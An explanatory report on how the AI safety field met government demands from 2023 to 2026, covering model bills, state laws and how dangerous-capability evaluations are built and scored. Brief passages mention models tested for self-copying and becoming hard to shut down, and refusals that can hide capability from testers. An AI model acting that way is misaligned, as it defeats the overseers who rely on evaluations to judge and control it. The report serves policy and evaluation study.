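# What the AI safety field was unprepared for when governments turned to it in 2023

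## What governments asked of AI safety researchers in 2023

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams who work mainly on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The two risks that come up most often are that a system escapes its operators' control and that a system helps someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer networks. The field developed separately from the larger body of work on bias, privacy and discrimination in automated decisions, and few people in government took much notice of it for most of its roughly twenty years.

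OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months officials in Washington, London and Brussels were looking for people who understood where the technology was heading. This was a policy window, a short period when lawmakers are unusually willing to act on a subject. Much of what officials wanted was concrete, such as text for a bill, a test they could require, or a standard a company could follow. The AI safety field had many arguments about why advanced AI might be dangerous, but much less material that officials could use.

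### How developers build a large model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model, developers feed it text, have it predict the next word or piece of a word (a token), measure the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In written testimony excerpted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the result to a phone's auto-complete function on a much larger and more complex scale. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

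A model's abilities come from the adjustments made during training, and no one writes them down in advance. Developers discover many of them only by trying out the finished model, which is why so many of the requests in 2023 depended on testing.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a language model a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

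because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the guess and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Regulators like this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty applies, such as reporting to the government. It picks out the largest efforts, and so, roughly, the frontier models: general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. It is a much looser guide to danger.

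### The field at the end of 2022

The AI safety field was small. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, with a 90 percent interval from 200 to 1,000. He estimated that about three quarters of them did technical research and the rest did governance research and advocacy.

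Hilton's total is a rough estimate. It took about two days and combined three methods, whose averages for technical staff ranged from 196 to 580. The governance estimates varied less, at 151, 100 and 81. By any of the three methods, roughly a hundred people studied AI policy or lobbied for it, and that was the total for all the world's governments combined.

The technical researchers worked on safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in a few university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. A group of twenty was large. The main governance organizations were the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (only some of whose staff worked on catastrophic risk) and the Future of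 Life Institute, which also campaigned.

Philanthropists gave the field tens of millions of dollars a year. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The FTX Future Fund, a newer donor and also one of the biggest, gave about $32 million between February and August 2022. It closed that November, the month ChatGPT came out, when its parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt.

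Some of this money did reach Washington. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* later described AI and biosecurity staffers, funded by Open Philanthropy, in congressional offices. Friendly staff are useful, but they still need someone to send them material to work with.

### The year in order

At first, officials mostly wanted to understand what ChatGPT was. R Street, a think tank that opposed licensing AI developers, wrote that fall in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) that AI had been "barely on Washington's radar screen" a year earlier.

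The first formal request came on 11 April, a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, asked in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) how outsiders could check a company's claims about its AI system. The public had until 12 June to answer. Most of the agency's examples came from areas such as hiring, insurance and finance, where catastrophic risk hardly comes up. Later in April, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large models because it wanted expertise of its own.

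On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asking each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". When Montgomery spoke of transparency and governance, Kennedy kept interrupting to ask which rules she meant and who would do the governing. He told Marcus, "please don't just use concepts. I'm looking for specificity."

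Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, an agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman proposed a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability, tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send names of people who might be.

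None of the three witnesses came from the field's nonprofits or university groups. The Future of Life Institute submitted a memorandum, which takes up about three pages of the nearly 1,500-page record. Several senators already favored a new regulator. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among them, and noted calls for an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The senators lacked specifics about which rules to adopt and who would run them.

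In May and June, an advocate who writes under the name Orpheus held about 50 to 70 meetings in congressional offices, and some staffers wanted to see bill text. Orpheus and hath recount the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, launched what he called the SAFE Innovation framework in a speech on 21 June. According to APS's *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development*, his aims included national security, accountability for misuse and AI systems that can explain how they reach their conclusions. He wanted experts in one room "doing years of work in a matter of months". Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation.

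The White House wanted something faster that didn't need a vote in Congress. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release and to let outsiders take part in the testing.

Schumer's forums began on 13 September. The nine held that fall had more than 150 participants, which is more than Hilton's estimate of the number of people working on AI safety governance. The subjects ranged from elections to copyright, with one forum on safeguarding against AI risks and another on national security. Schumer and his three colleagues hoped to find points of consensus that committees could turn into law. In their report, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published the following May, the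 senators mostly listed matters for committees to consider and urged them to agree on definitions of key terms.

President Joe Biden acted first, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (about eighty times the example above) and share the results of their safety tests. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidelines for such tests. The administration wanted to see what the largest developers were building and needed a testing method it could recommend to them. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

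Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Ministers wanted a shared account of the risks, and they wanted public bodies that could test models themselves. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own.

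On 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had added duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest applying to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission then needed people who could specify in detail what a company must do to comply.

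### Law, standard, test and audit

When Graham questioned Altman in May, he pointed out that there are standards for making ladders and that a buyer can sue the maker if a ladder fails. Much of this was missing for AI.

If a law forbids the release of any model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, somebody has to decide what "substantial" means. A technical standard is an agreed written specification that defines this by setting out which tasks to give the model, how hard testers must try to draw out its full ability, and what score is too high. The test, which researchers call an evaluation, produces the score. In an audit, someone independent examines the model or the developer against the standard and checks that the company ran the test properly and reported what it found.

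Tests, standards, audits and regulation depend on one another. People writing a standard have nothing to specify until there is a working test. If there is no standard, two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. Regulators who have no audit must rely on what the company tells them. A legislature can still pass the law first and hope the rest follows, which is more or less what the European Union did.

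NTIA officials noted early, in their Federal Register notice (2023), that people used the words "assessment" and "audit" without standard definitions. They also warned that there might be too few qualified auditors and no adequate standards for them to work from. Altman told Kennedy that auditors would check whether a model met "these percentages of performance on question X or Y", but in May 2023 experts did not broadly agree on which questions to use or what percentages to require.

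### Seven jobs, and what "unprepared" means

The year's requests come down to seven jobs.

| Job | How it came up in 2023 | What an official could have used |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the text of a bill | Staffers' questions; Schumer's reliance on committee chairs | Complete legislative text to adopt or amend |
| Test whether a model is dangerous | Altman's licensing plan; the July commitments; Executive Order 14110 | A procedure with a pass mark |
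| Write technical standards | NIST's task under the order; the AI Act | A specification that a firm can follow and a regulator can check |
| Audit a model by looking inside it | Schumer's aim of explainable AI; NTIA's questions about audits | A reliable way to read a model's reasons from its internal computations |
| Advise on China and national security | Graham's warning that rules must deal with China; the ninth forum | Evidence on what Chinese developers and officials would do |
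| Create an international agency | Senators' questions in May; Bletchley | A design with members, powers and rights of inspection |
| Cap the computing power used in training | The pause letter; compute thresholds in the order and the AI Act | A number, and a means of enforcing it |

Biden and the European negotiators set thresholds above which a developer takes on extra duties, rather than caps that no one may exceed. In 2023, the people asking for caps were mostly campaigners.

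The field was unprepared for one of these jobs if an official asked for a product and nobody had a usable version to hand over, even if people had already thought about the matter. For example, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed wider use of bounties for people who find safety flaws in AI systems. By 2023, that idea had got as far as a footnote in NTIA's notice.

People in the field disagreed at the time about whether it had been unprepared. In an online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), one participant from an industry lab wrote that they had long expected the subject to go mainstream, but gradually. They would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen how sudden it would be. Another participant rejected the idea that the field was unprepared, and pointed to sympathetic press coverage and funding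 from the British government. These views do not really conflict, because the field had succeeded in getting attention, and that attention led governments to ask for its help.

A third participant objected that the field could not predict what it would ask of policymakers or which arguments it would have to counter, so any plan would have become outdated every couple of years. This objection applies more to some of the jobs than to others. The text of a bill does depend on what its backers want, but a few good lawyers can draft one in weeks if someone pays them. A trustworthy test for dangerous abilities would have been useful whatever the field asked for, but developing one is a research problem, and it is doubtful that any amount of funding in 2022 would have produced one in time.

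## Supplying the text of a bill

Orpheus, the advocate who visited congressional offices in May and June 2023, had begun working on policy that March at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. One of his projects was to help it answer the NTIA's request for comment, which required thinking about which agency might oversee frontier models and what information it should collect. Although he hadn't set out to lobby anyone, he grew curious about how people in Congress would react to these ideas. According to Orpheus and hath, he first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, the vast majority of whom had never talked to a congressional staffer. Most called the idea of talking to staffers important but confusing, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

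He went anyway, with the Center's permission, and found it easy to get meetings. He sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, and enough of them replied to fill his calendar. He mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who hold junior or mid-level positions, and a few legislative directors. They asked him what a large language model is, how many companies build the most advanced ones, and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. They also asked about deepfakes. He had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did, and they were often glad that someone else was working on it.

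Orpheus described a licensing regime for frontier models, and many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation for it. He had only a comment to the NTIA of more than 20 pages, and halfway through the trip he started carrying a printed one-page summary. If he had made the trip again, he would have brought a short bill, a much shorter comment, and business cards, and carried the summary from the first day.

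This account comes from one person, Orpheus, who noted himself that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. They may also ask for text as a polite way to find out how serious a visitor is. About one office in ten, or perhaps half a dozen, was thinking of introducing a bill or taking a core part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help move legislation. These numbers are small, but a bill needs only one member to introduce it, and Orpheus had nothing to give the offices that were interested.

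### Twelve ideas, and 443 more

The field had policy ideas. The best-known public list from that spring was Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April 2023. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, but wrote the list in a personal capacity. In a few sentences each, he suggested tracking advanced chips, licensing the development of frontier models, requiring outside safety tests and incident reports, clarifying who is liable when an AI system does harm, and building ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

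To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail to be implemented immediately, although experts had begun drafting possible details for most of them. He also thought that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. He published the list because many people had been asking him for one. Few people were better placed to know what the field had prepared, so his statement is good evidence that finished proposals did not exist, at least for these twelve.

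A much longer list existed in private. Between mid-2022 and early 2023, Abi Olvera, working with the research organization Rethink Priorities, collected 443 policy ideas in a database, many of them from private Google Docs. Users could sort the ideas by expected impact, feasibility, specificity and relevant federal agency. Olvera made most of the rating decisions alone and warned that most of the ratings were quick and not based on expertise or careful analysis. The database had no column for the harm an idea might do, and it contained some duplicates.

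Only people already working on the subject, mainly at institutions focused on existential risk, could get access, and Olvera asked them not to discuss the details in the mainstream media. Some contributors had never published their ideas, and she worried that people would misread the weaker ones or act on them. A smaller public database held the best-rated ideas from public reports. But a Senate aide looking for the field's ideas would probably not have qualified for the full version, and its entries were only one line long. By July, enough collections were circulating that someone had compiled a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023), though the compiler admitted to not having read all of them.

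People in the field were this tentative partly because they did not know which policies would help. Muehlhauser had written two years earlier that it was hard to name any policy goal that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Someone who thinks that has little reason to spend months drafting statutory language. But many of the problems with a policy become visible only when somebody tries to write it down.

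### From one line to a statute

The fourth idea on Muehlhauser's list was to "track and require a license to develop frontier AI models." He added two sentences on why it would be useful.

Lawyers in Congress's Office of the Legislative Counsel put members' proposals into proper legal form, so an outsider's wording doesn't have to be perfect. But those lawyers can't decide the policy. Someone else has to settle which models need a license, who issues it and on what grounds, what happens to a company that trains a model without one, where a refused applicant can appeal, and who pays for the system.

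The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, worked through these decisions in its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill, which outsiders write for a lawmaker to adopt or amend. It posted the text by 11 March 2024, as a match for one part of an action plan by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, and promoted it on 9 April with a press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The blogger Zvi's clause-by-clause reading of the bill, *RTFB*, shows how much a single line can turn into.

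The drafters began by defining tiers of concern for AI systems, based initially on training compute. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations were of low concern, and their developers had no duties. Above that number, a developer had to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training and report if the model reached 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks. The model then counted as high-concern, and the developer needed a permit. The drafters left the definition of another tier, for extremely high-concern systems, to the new agency, which would have had 12 months to write it.

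The license became four permits, for hardware, for training, for possessing the finished model's parameters (its weights), and for deployment. Each permit covered one collection of hardware or one model, and a substantial change required a new application. A developer who wanted to add features that were not in the original training permit had to apply again, and Zvi could not work out what counted as a feature. The drafters provided a fast-track form of less than two pages for harmless uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

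The drafters also listed factors for officials to use in scoring each permit application, including how the developer would keep the model from escaping during training and whether the developer had a theory predicting how the model's abilities would develop. Before deployment, officials would look for evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", which roughly means that it would keep doing what its developers intend under a wide range of conditions, but no one had a test for that in 2024. Officials would also consider the applicant's reputation, which Zvi disliked because it would let them favor companies they knew and turn away companies they didn't like.

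The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by someone nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. These rules would have guarded against capture by the industry, but they would also have ruled out a good share of the qualified candidates, because the field had about 400 people and many of them worked on company safety teams. The bill would have let the agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150 percent of normal base pay in many posts.

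Three randomly chosen officials, whom the drafters called AI judges, would decide each application within 60 days. A refused applicant could appeal to a board that could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi thought this gave the extra chances to the wrong side, the company. Courts give defendants several chances because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person, but here the worst error was approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments Zvi published, pointed out that the bill gave a second official legal standing to object if the head of the agency was not cautious enough.

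Anyone who trained a model after officials had refused the permit, or who defied an emergency order, faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanor carrying six months to a year. A developer who never applied therefore risked a much shorter sentence than one who applied, was refused and went ahead anyway. This is an ordinary drafting mistake and easy to fix, but nobody could find it in a proposal that only said "require a license".

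The drafters provided for application fees, with exemptions for research and open-source projects, but gave no amounts. A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a narrower model bill. It covered only AI models that cost at least $1 billion to train, and independent auditors would examine a model before officials issued a permit. This time the center's *Model Legislation* page included a cost estimate.

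When the Center's staff discussed the bill in Washington, one of the most common questions was which cabinet department would run the new office. To answer it, they had to study the organization charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST seemed the natural home because it already worked on AI risk, but it is not a regulatory agency, and its staff did not want to host any enforcement. The Center eventually concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a new regulatory office. Academic papers on AI governance seldom discuss what NIST's staff want to be responsible for, and the Center found out by drafting a bill and asking people about it.

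### No sponsor, and a good deal of hostility

The Center had the text of a bill ready 10 months after Orpheus's first meetings. But Politico Pro, quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), reported that the bill had no congressional sponsors when it came out.

Critics of regulation attacked the bill at once, mostly for its breadth. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, said he had never read a more authoritarian piece of technology legislation in his policy career. Zvi, who collected these reactions, sided with the bill on most points. He also asked someone with experience in politics unrelated to AI to read it, without sharing his own view. That reader thought it was professionally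 drafted and "a very good v1", and objected mainly to creating a new agency instead of using an existing one.

Some of the criticism was fair. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down an agency's rule, and the agency may not then issue another that is substantially the same. Under the draft, a new rule would count as different if a single important threshold or consequence changed by at least 20 percent, so an agency could have raised a penalty by 20 percent and reissued the rule. Chilson singled out this provision, and Zvi agreed that it should go. The draft also barred courts from weakening a rule that tightened the definitions or scoring criteria unless there was clear and convincing evidence that weakening it was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

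The emergency powers let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress and, during it, suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development. Zvi defended this, arguing that a president facing a truly dangerous system would need some such power and would probably act with or without it. He may be right, but powers this wide still make a poor opening offer to a legislature. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to the severability clause, which tells courts what to do with the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. The drafters had asked judges to rewrite an unconstitutional provision so that it reduced risk as far as the Constitution allows. Mittelsteadt read this as saying that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply, while Zvi, on a second look, thought it was good law.

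It is hard to say how much the breadth of the Center's bill hurt its chances, since narrower bills also failed. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney proposed in December 2024, would have created a new office in the Commerce Department, the same solution the Center had reached. That bill is now defunct.

People who wanted less regulation could write model bills too. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute that paired transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year "national learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. Ball wrote it alone, which suggests that a field with tens of millions of dollars a year could always have afforded to draft bills.

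### Europe already had a draft

Brussels was the exception. The European Commission had published a full draft of the AI Act in April 2021, so a group that wanted something in the law could propose an amendment instead of writing a whole statute. The Future of Life Institute had been pressing since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, and the member states were working on provisions of that kind before ChatGPT came out. The draft already set out the definitions, regulators, fines and appeals, so the institute could concentrate on the one change it wanted.

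The Commission wrote its draft for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, and the duties that negotiators later added for general-purpose models do not fit it perfectly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by LawAI, gives an example. Developers of the most advanced models have to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems, and it treats a model as a component of a system. How much a developer must report therefore depends on a definition that was not written for models.

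### California and New York

The first bill on frontier safety to pass a legislature in the United States was California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and lawmakers had amended it at least four times by the end of April. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, where Orpheus had worked, was an official sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes a bill or helps develop it.

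SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

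Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and it requires less of developers. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. Wiener drew on the report of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two nonprofits that work on AI safety, were among the bill's official sponsors. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

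New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), that version applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The New York State Senate stressed standardized disclosure and prompt incident reporting in the amending bill's findings.

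| Text | Stage | Months after May 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Introduced, February 2024 | 9 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Posted, March 2024 | 10 | No sponsor at release |
| Romney's bill | Proposed, December 2024 | 19 | Defunct |
| California's SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | 28 | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | 31 | Law |
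| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 37 | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July 2026 | 38 | Not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Under discussion, September 2026 | 40 | Talks stalled |

By 2026 the states were converging on laws that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this design, with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the California and New York laws. A framework law is much easier to draft than a licensing law. The company writes its own thresholds and precautions, so the legislature doesn't need to know which test scores are dangerous, and officials don't have to approve anything before a release. But a framework law also gives the state much less control over the company's decisions than licensing would.

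### Congress in 2026

The federal text that Orpheus's staffers had asked about arrived three years later. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

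That last provision, known as preemption, turned safety groups against a draft whose aims they largely shared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said this did not justify overriding the states. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake". His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

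Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more focused bill, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office shows that the bill involved most of the same decisions that the Center for AI Policy had to make for its 2024 model bill.

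The sponsors' bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the threshold for the model bill's first duties, and adds tiers based on a company's revenue and AI spending. It gives oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which is close to the arrangement the Center arrived at after its talks with NIST. It requires published frameworks and yearly audits instead of permits. The very largest developers must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to calculate this, so the verifiers would have to answer the hardest question in the bill themselves.

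The two bills differ most on emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A bipartisan bill now included the power to stop a dangerous model, which critics in 2024 had called authoritarian, but with much tighter limits on its use. The sponsors kept preemption, aimed at laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but this time their summary did not give it a three-year limit.

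The House was slow to act on AI bills. None of the eleven that had cleared committee had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senate negotiators, meanwhile, were considering something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws. They had not agreed on who would run the safety tests and had published no text. *US senators weigh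 requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that pressure on them was growing because an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about extinction.

On 16 September, safety groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, joined by consumer groups such as Consumer Reports, sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They offered no statutory language. This mattered less than it would have in 2023, because by then the senators had their own drafters and several bills to borrow from, and the groups wanted to influence a choice between known options.

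Less than two weeks later the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee announced her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

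By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. California and New York had passed frontier safety laws, and Trahan's office lists a third, Illinois's SB 315. State legislators and their staffs wrote the California and New York laws, and nonprofits in the field helped with California's. Neither law includes the developer licensing requirement that staffers had asked to see in writing in 2023.

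## Testing whether a model is dangerous

An official deciding whether to license a model needs a test result that can settle whether the model may go ahead. A few tests existed in 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had examined frontier models for the ability to gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Companies also hired specialists to "red-team" their models, or attack them in search of harmful outputs. These tests could reveal alarming behavior, but none had an agreed pass mark.

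### From a threat to a verdict

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what they would try to do, and which obstacle an AI model might remove for them. Someone who wants a biological weapon could be a lone amateur, a trained biologist or a small group, and could lack knowledge, laboratory skill or materials. In 2023 experts had not agreed on which of these cases to test. The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) covered individuals looking for information about known threats. The researchers found that a quick web search already turned up step-by-step methods, and that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. If they were right, the trial measured help with one of the easier parts of making a biological weapon.

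Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task that is safe to run and similar enough to be informative. The cheapest proxy is an exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on this test. But a beginner who copies the answers from a chatbot may not be able to do the lab work, unlike a virologist who can answer the questions.

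Even scoring, which looks like the simplest part of testing, caused a surprising amount of trouble. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could move a model's accuracy by about 5 percent. Some developers also gave their models solved examples first, which raises the score, and others didn't. Developers choose the format, and a few points can put a model on either side of a legal limit, such as the 80 percent in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill.

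Anthropic also ran a test for social bias on which the ideal score was zero, and some of its models got it. One of the test's designers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions, and they weren't. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same weakness, because a model that refuses to answer can look just like one that doesn't know. This is still a problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes what happened when testers counted the refusals of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as failures instead of passing those questions to another model. Its overall score on one company's index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its scores in sensitive subjects collapsed. An attacker who gets around the refusals has a more capable model than those scores indicate.

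Someone then has to decide what score is too high. OpenAI used 8 out of 10 as its threshold for increased concern, but acknowledged that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

Even a good threshold only describes performance on the proxy task. To estimate the risk of an attack, officials also need to know how many people would try, how many would fail for other reasons, and how much harm the rest would do. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a way to estimate that risk from past attacks, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. In one of its hypothetical cases, an AI system raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. Officials in 2023 had no agreed method for turning a number like that into an estimate of risk.

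### Getting a model to do its best

A model that fails a task when a tester simply asks it to do the task may succeed if the tester tells it to reason step by step, gives it a web browser, or trains it briefly on examples. Researchers call this work elicitation. Testers who do too little of it underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put a size on the problem. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute C, and a cheap improvement then raises its performance. Let C′ be the compute that would have been needed to reach the same performance without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

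gain = C′ / C

Most of the surveyed improvements raised performance by as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would have, and many were equivalent to more than 20 times. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. In one example, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks for mathematics and factual knowledge.

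Davidson and colleagues calculated these gains from other people's published results and did not have high confidence in any single figure. The gains also tend to be narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic and not much else. Even so, a model that a regulator tests in March may be noticeably stronger by September, without anyone having trained a new model. The researchers suggested a safety buffer, with precautions starting at a level of ability below the dangerous one. How wide the buffer needs to be depends on how much future improvements will add, which was an open question in 2023.

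Elicitation can change which of two models looks better. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) describes how Google announced a record MMLU score for its Gemini Ultra model, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 with the help of a new prompting method. When each model instead answered each question 32 times and the majority answer counted, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting technique that narrowly won the record back for GPT-4.

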